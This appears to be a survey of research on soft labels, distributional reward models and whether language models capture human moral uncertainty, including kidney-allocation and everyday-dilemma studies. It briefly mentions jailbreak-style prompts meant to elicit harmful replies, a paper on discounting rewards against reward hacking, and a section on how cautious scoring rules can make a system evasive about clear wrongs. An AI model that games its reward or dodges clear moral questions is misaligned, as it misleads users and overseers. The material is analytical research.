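| Six are torn and pick A, four are sure of B | 23% | 36% |

The top row matters most for moral uncertainty. When ten hesitant people lean the same way, weighting produces complete certainty, because reducing every weight equally leaves the balance unchanged. In the other two rows, weighting shifts the result further towards the confident side, which is a problem if confidence reflects temperament or taboo more than good reasons.

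Weights make more sense than soft labels when an answer may carry no information, for example because the annotator misunderstood the question, and soft labels are better when the annotator understood it but was unsure. A developer can use both by giving a low weight to a soft label from someone whose ratings have proved unreliable.

### Whether softness itself helps

The best-known experiment on soft labels comes from image recognition. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H, with more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 small pictures, or about 50 each. They reported that classifiers trained on the share of votes for each label were more accurate and more robust than classifiers trained on the original labels. But collecting 50 judgments per picture also corrects original labels that were wrong, and the experiment didn't separate this benefit from the benefit of using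 soft labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of softening them, using pictures of digits. Some pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others from a set that a neural network had generated to be ambiguous. About six people judged each picture, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The team trained three kinds of small neural network on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels. Comparing the results for original and majority labels shows the effect of correction, and comparing those for majority and soft labels shows the effect of softness.

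| Test pictures | Accuracy gain from correction, in points | Accuracy gain from softness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Generated, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Generated, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels mattered most for generated digits that people found clear, since many of those digits had the wrong label. Softening the labels helped in every row, although some of the gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between training runs.

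Soft labels made a larger difference to the models' probabilities. On disputed handwritten digits, the most capable network's KL divergence from the human labels was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On undisputed digits it was about 0.18 with all three kinds of label.

The study also tested one small use of hesitation, giving "unsure" answers half the weight of "yes" answers. If an annotator answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1, equal weighting gives each digit 0.5, while half weighting gives them 0.67 and 0.33. The two versions performed almost identically, with KL divergences of 0.66 and 0.67 in the example above. Both versions used "unsure" answers to decide which digits to include, so this result doesn't show that those answers were uninformative. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that their results carry over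 to language, and uncertainty about a blurry digit is much simpler than uncertainty about a moral conflict.

Singh and colleagues compared hard and soft labels on both text and images. They took each hard label from the majority of the same votes that made up the soft label, so correction can't explain the differences.

| Task | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels |
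|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous pictures from CIFAR-10H | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels significantly improved accuracy only on the sentence task, but they significantly reduced the KL divergence on all three tasks, by 13%, 16% and 32%. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but that matches only the reduction on the picture task, and the mean of the three is about 20%. One would expect soft-label training to lower the divergence, since it minimises the quantity that the test measures.

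### Soft labels for moral text

*Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) provides the evidence closest to moral annotation. Falk and Lapesa used tweets and Reddit posts labelled with moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and arguments labelled with human values, such as being honest. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on either the majority's labels or the share of annotators who chose each label. The F1 score below measures how well each version predicted the majority's labels, where 1 is perfect. The correlation shows whether the model was more uncertain about texts on which people disagreed more.

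| Dataset | F1, majority labels | F1, soft labels | Correlation, majority labels | Correlation, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.639 | 0.634 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reddit posts | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Tweets | 0.828 | 0.821 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Soft labels improved the match with human disagreement and slightly reduced accuracy on all three datasets. The comparison slightly favours the majority-label model, because its probabilities were averaged over five trained models. On Reddit posts, the soft-label model also remained too uncertain when the annotators agreed. Soft labels didn't reliably protect minority views. For the annotators whom the models fitted least well, the soft-label model's predictions were worse than the majority-label model's on Reddit posts (0.620 against 0.665) but slightly better on the other two datasets.

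These soft labels are coarse because a typical text has only three to five annotations. With three votes, a label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The annotators also judged which moral concerns a text expressed, not what is right. Someone can be certain that a tweet appeals to loyalty without knowing whether its author is right.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used the same collection of tweets to predict each of its 23 annotators' labels separately. A standard model that didn't know who was answering had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. Letting the model learn how readily each person used each label raised the score to 66.8, and giving each person more flexible adjustments raised it to 72.8. Much of the disagreement was therefore predictable from who was answering, which a pooled soft label would have hidden. Some of the gain may have come from the topics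 of the tweets, because groups of annotators worked on different topics and a person's identity could reveal the topic. The collection can't show how much individual annotators wavered.

It makes sense to keep each person's answers separate for as long as possible, because a developer can average individual predictions later. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on subjective text that scored systems separately for predicting soft labels and for predicting individual annotators' answers. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that used a language model to predict each annotator's answers and then combined the predictions into soft labels, with competitive results.

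None of these experiments on moral or other subjective text used response time, stated difficulty or repeated answers to make its labels. Falk and Lapesa recommend that future projects record how confident each annotator is about each item. Some projects already have hesitation data but don't use it to make labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which is about image labels, reports that individual votes took an average of 1.73 to 2.28 seconds, but uses the times to measure labelling costs.

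To test whether measuring hesitation helps, a developer could train three models on the same moral answers. The first would use hard labels, and the second would use labels softened according to each annotator's hesitation. The third would use the same amounts of softening, but shuffled among each annotator's answers, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times. If the shuffled labels worked as well as the hesitation-based ones, the benefit would come from softer labels in general, and the developer could soften every label equally without measuring hesitation.

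## Reward models that predict a spread of values

If annotators split almost evenly over two replies, an ordinary reward model can only match the split by giving the replies similar scores. It does this both when the replies are equally good and nobody feels strongly about either, and when one reply is bland and some people love the other and some hate it. A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number, so it can represent the difference between these two cases.

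In the most common version, each reply has a bell curve of scores with a mean and a standard deviation, or spread. The chance that people prefer A is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

P(A over B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(spread A² + spread B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is S-shaped like the sigmoid, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. The square root is the total spread, so if A leads by 1 and the total spread is 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 84% of the time.

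### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced this approach to deal with hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't part of the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random lapses in judgment. It would also include whatever makes the same person pick patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday. A spread learned from comparisons therefore mixes disagreement, doubt and noise.

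In a hypothetical example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the reward model learns to favor responses that leave the grant out. Leaving it out slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

The paper proves that, when annotators compare all pairs of options equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins. Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. A direct reply recommends reporting the friend, a balanced reply sets out both sides, and a refusal avoids the question. Of 100 annotators, sixty rank the direct reply first and the refusal last, while the other forty rank the balanced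 reply first and the direct reply last.

| Reply | Against direct | Against balanced | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the balanced reply first, although 60 of 100 people prefer the direct one. Without the refusal in the data, the direct reply would have ranked first. Those 60 people could also have put the direct reply first by pretending to prefer the refusal to the balanced reply, so annotators can have a reason to misreport their views.

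The Borda count also gives little weight to very strong preferences, which is why the grant loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the options' average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving strong preferences more weight isn't always better, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

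The researchers tested two distributional models, one that predicts a bell curve of scores for each reply and one that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In some of the training comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful reply, and in others they chose the more harmless one, but the models were trained without labels showing which instruction applied. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

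| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread made the models slightly worse until the team used it cautiously, scoring each reply by its 1% quantile, the value the reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. The hidden context was a conflict between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can detect an annotator's doubt.

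### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

Choices depend only on the ratio of the lead to the spread, so the spread has the same problem as the noise in Khorasani and colleagues' model. A lead of 1 with a total spread of 1 gives a probability of 84%, and so does a lead of 3 with a total spread of 3. Fang, Han and colleagues prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

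Chatbot data make this worse, because annotators compare only replies that answer the same prompt. A developer could triple the means and spreads for every moral question, leave the cookery questions alone, and the model would still predict exactly the same choices. A rule such as "if the spread is above 2, ask the user" would have no fixed meaning.

Rescaling doesn't change which of two replies has the higher quantile, but dividing the spread differently between them can, and votes on a single pair don't show how it is divided. Suppose A's mean score is 1 point higher than B's. The model predicts an 84% chance that A is preferred if A has a spread of 1 and B has none, and also if B has a spread of 1 and A has none. At the 10% quantile, A is 0.28 points behind B in the first case and 2.28 points ahead in the second. A cautious system that chooses by this quantile would pick B in the first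 case and A in the second, although the votes would look identical.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the same person judged both replies. Suppose a strict annotator would score the replies 2 and 4, and a lenient one 6 and 8. Both prefer the second reply by two points. The mean scores are 4 and 6 and both spreads are 2, so the formula predicts that only 76% of people will prefer the second reply. A model trained on their unanimous choices would have to learn spreads smaller than those of the scores people would give.

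Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need comparisons of three replies, rather than two, when annotators differ in ways the data don't record. Three-way comparisons would reveal more about how preferences vary, but the bell-curve model would still need something outside the comparisons to set its scale.

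### Setting the scale with absolute judgments

Fang and colleagues add judgments of single replies, which they call anchors. Each anchor records whether a reply is above a low quality threshold and whether it is above a high one, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. The chance that a reply's score is above a threshold t is

Φ((mean − t) / spread).

Two thresholds give two equations, enough to find the mean and the spread. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a reply above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and spread are both 1. If only 69% put it above 0 and 50% still put it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

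The team trained its models on four datasets with several votes on each pair and used the vote shares as soft labels. With MultiPref and a small language model, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for a bell-curve model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a benchmark of human preferences, one of the anchored models scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

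AI systems supplied the anchors because the datasets had no suitable human ratings. The models with anchors learned from an AI judge's score for each reply, which the other models didn't receive, and this extra information may explain much of the improvement. The mathematics also treats each anchor as one draw from the range of human opinion, but a scoring model gives the same reply the same score every time. The predicted spread may therefore reflect how well the network predicts the AI judge's scores more than how much people differ.

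Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, use a scale from 1 to 9. Their model reads a reply, and the language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become the distribution of scores. The chance that A wins is

P(A over B) = sum over s of (chance that A scores s × chance that B scores below s).

This kind of reward model can predict a distribution with more than one peak. Suppose response A has a 50% chance of scoring 2 and a 50% chance of scoring 8, while response B always scores 5. Both have a mean of 5, and A beats B half the time. An ordinary reward model would give them the same score, but this one can also represent that A is divisive.

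Comparisons don't determine what a score of 7 means, so the team added labels that put bad replies at 1 to 3, normal ones at 4 to 6 and good ones at 7 to 9. For general prompts, an AI system produced the labels and people made simple corrections. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the labels cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. They also raised accuracy on a benchmark of factual and technical correctness from 66.1% to 67.3%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, possibly because of errors in the AI labels. Chen and colleagues trained on about 130,000 public pairs that record only a chosen and a rejected reply. They argue that separate peaks can represent disagreement between annotators, but their main experiments don't compare the peaks with several people's ratings.

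### Spreads with several peaks

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model can produce a distribution of any shape. It starts with random noise and gradually removes it in ten steps, guided by the prompt and the reply, until a score remains. The team repeats this 32 times for each reply. If the scores form two clusters, the model has predicted two common opinions.

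One version learned from 569,000 examples rated on an absolute scale for qualities such as helpfulness. The other learned from 273,000 preference pairs without ratings, so the developers had to choose a scale themselves. They set the target score for each preferred reply one point above the target for the rejected one, so a slight preference got the same gap as a strong one.

To test the version trained on ratings, the team used replies that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 24% of these replies had received both low and high ratings. The model's predicted distribution for helpfulness was on average 0.80 points away from people's actual ratings, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every reply. For correctness, the model was also closer (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures.

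| People's helpfulness ratings | Replies for which the model predicted several peaks |
|---|---|
| Differed by at most one point | 37.6% |
| Differed by two points or more | 55.5% |
| Included both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The model predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed, but it also predicted them for over a third of the replies on which people nearly agreed. The ratings came from different people, so they can't show whether any one person was torn.

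| Source | Shape of the spread | What sets the scale | Several judgments per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Bell curve or fixed set of scores | Nothing in the comparisons | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Bell curve | Anchors from AI systems | In training |
| Chen and colleagues | Probabilities for 1 to 9 | Mostly AI labels with human corrections | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Any shape | Ratings, or a gap the developers chose | In testing |

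### Divided people and ignorant models

A reward model can also be unsure because it has seen too few similar examples. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for measuring it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in people's answers that would remain no matter how much data the model had.

Developers often measure a model's ignorance by training several versions of it, called an ensemble, and checking where their predictions differ. The formula that splits votes into wavering and disagreement also works here, with models in place of people. If p is one model's probability that a person will choose A, then

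total variance = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p).

If every model predicts 0.5, the ignorance term is 0 and the human term is 0.25. If half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the ignorance term is 0.16 and the human term is 0.09. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but more data would help only in the second case. If annotators are torn over the two kidney patients, more labels should make the models agree on a probability near 0.5.

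Hesitation data could inform the human part of the uncertainty. They can show that an annotator found a question close, but not that the model's training data lacked similar questions. A model might have no training data on a new kind of transplant even if every annotator would judge it instantly. The distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately exclude this second kind of uncertainty, and their spreads would remain even with unlimited data. *RewardUQ* instead treats each reply's reward as a fixed number and measures only the model's uncertainty about it. An ensemble of distributional models could capture both kinds, because each model would predict how much people vary, and the differences between models would show how far to trust those predictions.

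### What a system can do with the spread

Suppose a user describes the two kidney patients to a chatbot and asks who should get the kidney. One reply names patient A and defends the choice. Its mean score is 3, with a spread of 2 because some people like a clear answer and others strongly object to this one. Another reply, which explains the case for each patient, has a mean score of 2 and a spread of 0.5.

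| Rule | Names patient A | Explains both sides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | Names patient A |
| Mean − 0.4 × spread | 2.2 | 1.8 | Names patient A |
| 10% quantile | 0.44 | 1.36 | Explains both sides |
| 1% quantile | −1.65 | 0.84 | Explains both sides |

About 69% of people would prefer the reply that names patient A, so a system that follows the mean or the majority will give that reply. A system that uses any quantile below about 25% will explain both sides instead. The data can't determine how cautious to be, because that depends on how bad it would be to give a reply that some people find unacceptable.

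Wang and colleagues tested two uses of the spread. Subtracting 0.4 times the spread from the mean improved the choice between candidate replies by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting. Abstaining on the 30% of pairs whose two score distributions were hardest to tell apart helped much more, raising accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. Someone still has to decide the skipped pairs, which may include most of the difficult moral questions.

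Another way to discount risky options is to divide by the uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

mean / (1 + λ × (α × model uncertainty + β × annotator spread)),

where λ sets the overall caution, and α and β set the weight of each kind of uncertainty. In a simulated grid with tempting but harmful squares, this cut visits to those squares by 93.6% compared with a standard learning system. The annotators were simulated too.

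The formula works as intended only when the mean is positive. Suppose λ, α and β are all 1 and the model uncertainty is 0. An action with a mean of −10 and an annotator spread of 4 then gets a score of −2, which beats an action with a mean of −3 on which everyone agrees. The system would choose the much worse action because people disagreed about how bad it was. The zero point of a preference reward model is arbitrary, so a developer would have to fix it before using this formula.

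What a system should do also depends on where the spread comes from. A 50/50 vote could come from individuals who waver, firm camps that disagree, or people who would have abstained if they could. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't identify the source. Repeated questions can distinguish wavering individuals from firm camps, and an option to abstain would show how many people prefer not to choose.

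They measure lasting disagreement by a number, τ, that runs from 0 to 1:

τ = 2 × (rate at which different people disagree − rate at which one person changes their answer).

For the most evenly split kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study, these rates were about 50% and 20%, so τ is about 0.6. The proposed rule is to ask for more information if many people abstain, to personalise the system if few abstain but τ is high, and otherwise to treat the disagreement as noise and average it out. In simulations with a cut-off of 0.15 for each measure, the rule worked reliably only with data on both repeats and abstentions.

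This rule has two problems when applied to moral questions. It would call for personalisation in the kidney pair, but a hospital with one kidney can't give it to a different patient for each annotator. It would also classify people who are truly torn as noise if they don't abstain and their answers waver. A developer shouldn't assume that every change of answer is an error, just as Saravanan and colleagues don't assume that every lasting disagreement reflects a legitimate difference in values.

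| Source of the spread | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The model has seen few similar cases | Pass the question to a person and collect more labels |
| Annotators hold firm but opposite views | Present both sides, or ask what matters to the user |
| Individual annotators are torn | Explain the considerations and why the question is hard |
| The answer depends on missing facts | Ask the user for the facts |
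| Annotators were tired or confused | Correct the labels and leave the reply alone |

### Whether hesitation could supply the scale

Response time seems a natural way to set the scale, because seconds are an absolute unit. In the drift-diffusion model, tripling both the drift and the noise variance leaves the choices unchanged but makes answers three times as fast. With a boundary of 1.5, the clear annotator's average would fall from 1.36 seconds to 0.45. Choices and times together could therefore separate preference strength from noise.

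A developer can estimate the noise in a drift-diffusion model from choices and response times only if they know how cautious the annotator is, which the model represents as a boundary. Otherwise, multiplying the drift, the boundary and the noise's standard deviation by three changes neither the choices nor the times. The noise is also variation within one decision, so it wouldn't show how much people differ. Each response time is for a pair of replies, so it can't show which reply people are unsure about.

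Ratings of how much better one reply is than the other would be more useful. If people rate A 3 points better on average and 84% of them choose it, the bell-curve formula gives a total spread of 3 points. This sets the scale for the pair but still doesn't show how to divide the spread between the two replies. Repeated comparisons don't set a scale, because one person's rate of choosing A also depends only on the ratio of A's average lead to the spread.

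The most direct solution would be for people to supply the anchors. After reading a single reply, an annotator could say how sure they are that it is at least acceptable and how sure that it is good. If the thresholds for acceptable and good were 0 and 1, one person's answers of 84% and 50% would give a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. The average of the squared spreads across annotators would measure their doubt, and the variance of their means would measure their disagreement. Fang and colleagues' models still beat nearly all the alternatives on RewardBench with half the anchors, so a project might need to ask these questions about only some replies.

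This is a proposal. Nobody trained the reward models described here on response times, certainty ratings or repeated answers from the same person. Annotators may mean different things by "acceptable" or "84% sure", which would look like disagreement about the reply. A project should repeat some of the anchor questions to check for this.

### When caution makes a system evasive

A spread learned from tired or confused annotators could make a system evasive about things that are clearly wrong. Suppose a user asks for help getting a grandparent with dementia to sign over a house. One reply refuses and calls the plan exploitation. Another says that families see these matters differently. Ratings of the refusal are scattered because some annotators judged it at the end of a long session and a legal term in it confused others. Suppose the refusal has a mean of 3 and a spread of 2, and the vague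 reply has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the same numbers as in the kidney example. Choosing by the 10% quantile again favors the vague reply.

Cautious rules tend to favour bland replies because few people object strongly to them. But caution also reduced the preference for harmful replies in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, so dropping it entirely would lose that benefit. A developer could use the cautious rule only when there is evidence of real moral doubt, for example when rested annotators who understood the question say that no further facts would settle it.

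## Checking whether a model is unsure where people are

A developer who trains a model on graded labels needs to know whether it is unsure about the same questions people are unsure about, or just less confident about everything. Testing this requires human answers that were left out of training. Holding out whole questions is safest, because a model trained on nine people's answers to a question can use them to predict the tenth.

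### Calibration

The simplest check is calibration. Suppose the model gives patient A a probability of about 0.7 on each of a set of questions that have 200 held-out answers in total. If the model is well calibrated, about 140 of those answers will be A.

The developer should compare the model with people's individual answers, not with majority labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item that splits people 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error against that label, but it captures none of the disagreement.

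Calibration also can't show whether a model is unsure about the same questions people are. If people choose A in 70% of all test answers, a model that assigns A a probability of 0.7 on every question is perfectly calibrated, even though it treats easy and hard questions alike.

### Correlation and distance

Ni and colleagues compare models with people on two further measures. Variance correlation (VarCorr) is the correlation across questions between the variance of people's answers and the variance the model predicts. If a share p of people choose A, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p). Distributional alignment (DistAlign) is the average absolute difference between the share of people who choose A and the share the model predicts, so lower is better.

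Each measure can mislead on its own, as these examples from the paper show.

| People's shares for A on two questions | Model's shares for A | VarCorr | DistAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.33 | −1 | 0.07 |
| 0.33 and 0.40 | 0.15 and 0.40 | 1 | 0.09 |

The model in the top row has a perfect VarCorr even though it is far too confident. The model in the middle row has the best DistAlign, but it is more unsure about the question on which people agree more. VarCorr also does not distinguish a share of 0.2 from a share of 0.8, because both have a variance of 0.16.

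A developer who checks only how often a model is unsure overall can miss an even worse failure. In this invented example, people and two models can flip a coin instead of choosing which patient gets a kidney.

| Pair of patients | People who flip | Flips by model 1 | Flips by model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drinks a week or four | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Younger drinker or older non-drinker | 40% | 40% | 20% |
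| Aged 30 or 45 | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Aged 30 or 90 | 5% | 10% | 55% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Overall, both models flip exactly as often as people do. Across the four pairs, however, model 1's flip rates have a correlation of 0.99 with people's and differ from them by an average of 5 points, while model 2's have a correlation of −0.96 and differ by an average of 35 points.

Even a perfect model won't get a perfect score, because the human shares contain sampling error. If a population is evenly split and ten people answer, the share who choose A will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. A developer can find a realistic target by dividing the annotators into two random halves and measuring how well one half's answers predict the other's.

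Vote shares don't isolate individual doubt, so the developer can also correlate the model's uncertainty with people's average stated certainty on each question.

### Repeats and shuffled signals

Repeated questions held out from training provide another test of individual doubt. If a model predicts that a person has a 70% chance of choosing A, it also predicts a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that the person will give different answers when asked twice. The developer can group the repeated questions by the model's prediction and check whether answers changed as often as predicted.

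This check would expose a model that mistakes disagreement among people for individual uncertainty. On the most evenly split kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study, such a model would predict that half of the answers change, but only about a fifth did.

The last check compares the model with one trained on the same hesitation data, shuffled among each annotator's answers. Both models should learn a similar overall rate of doubt. If hesitation carries information about particular questions, the model trained on the unshuffled data should have a higher VarCorr and predict the repeats better. Training on several different shuffles will show how large a difference could arise by chance.

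### Coin flips in the kidney study

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the kidney choices that earlier studies had given to people. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. When they had to choose a patient, people went against the majority on that pair in 17% of their answers, while a model departed from its own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers. This is a little unfair because it compares many people with one model, and a single person is also fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that people will often put their questions to a single deployed model, so its range of answers matters.

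The coin flip is a fairer test, since individuals use it too. In McElfresh and colleagues' original experiment, people chose the coin flip in about 30% of their answers. The models rarely chose it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most, did so far less often than people. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose the replacement.

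Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, didn't produce human-like doubt either. At a temperature of 2, twice the default, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped the coin, but they also often produced gibberish.

The team then fine-tuned four smaller models on human decisions. The data came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The team used 30 of each person's answers for training (3,960 in all) and ten for testing. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a person's answer. The simple neural network had no language training and learned only from these data.

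| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Simple neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |

None of the four language models flipped the coin before fine-tuning, and all of them flipped it often afterwards. But more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

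Suppose that out of 100 answers, people flipped in 32, the model flipped in 20, and both flipped in 8. The two error rates would be exactly 60% and 75%. A model that flipped in 20 answers at random would match people's flips about six times. So if people flipped roughly as often as in the original experiment, the fine-tuned models were little better than chance at matching individual flips.

### Why single answers may produce misplaced doubt

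Each training example contained one pair of patients and one person's answer, but did not identify the person. Suppose three in ten people flip on a certain kind of pair. Nothing about the patients explains why some people flip and others decide, so the best the model can learn is a 30% chance of flipping. When it gives a single answer, it flips 30% of the time, and 70% of those flips will be on questions where the person decided.

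Even a perfect model of the group would therefore do badly on this test. The mismatches show that the models couldn't predict which person would flip, but they don't show that the models were unsure about the wrong pairs. To check that, the developer would need to have several people judge each test pair and compare the share who flipped with the model's probability of flipping.

Other results from the study suggest that answers depend a lot on who is answering. When Dickerson and colleagues fitted a separate small network to 20 of each person's answers, it predicted 76.1% of that person's other answers with the coin allowed, compared with 66.6% for the network that pooled everyone. The two tests divided the data differently, so the comparison is rough. Large language models didn't use the 20 answers as well when given them as examples in a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47.2% to 54.3%,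 but GPT-4o got slightly worse.

Single answers also don't show how close a person came to flipping. A certainty rating would add information about doubt to every training example, including those without a flip. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the distribution of human choices, as is done with soft labels, but they didn't test this.

### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with people on 1,618 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and each had about 32 readers' verdicts on average. The team reworded the posts to make models less likely to recognise them, then asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given.

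The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from people's by an average of 25 percentage points. The difference was small when people agreed and rose to about 34 points when they were almost evenly split. Much of this rise is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict will be 5 points off when people split 95 to 5 and 50 points off when they split evenly. The result is good evidence that the models were too decisive about contested dilemmas, but it doesn't show that they judged those dilemmas less well.

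The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. When the team prompted models with sets of values drawn from people's reasons, the models' verdicts came closer to the human distribution.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. On 60% of these, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the moral rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were in that range on at most 20% of the dilemmas.

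Two small, older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, were in the middle range about as often as people. But when Sauter and Schirmer classified each dilemma as leaning one way, leaning the other or ambiguous, these models matched the human classification only 30% to 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. This is the failure from the invented example, in which a model is unsure about as often as it should be, but about the wrong dilemmas.

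Models seem to have become more decisive over time. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which supplied the original dilemmas, found that most models were highly uncertain about the ambiguous ones, although most from OpenAI and Anthropic were already confident. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training on human preferences penalises noncommittal replies, but didn't test this explanation.

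The study also changed the details of the dilemmas. People became about 12 percentage points more willing to break a rule when the person in danger was close to them. Reminding them of the good consequences had a smaller effect. Most models reacted more to the reminder than to the closeness. A model can therefore match people on the original question but, when the facts change, become more or less sure for different reasons than people do.

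Longer reasoning may not help models match human disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with ordinary chatbots built on the same underlying models. On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of the comparisons. Ordinary chatbots usually did better when the prompt asked them to think step by step, so the problem may be the training rather than reasoning itself. The items covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, so results might differ for moral dilemmas. In a separate check, Sauter and Schirmer found that turning on reasoning made little difference to their results.

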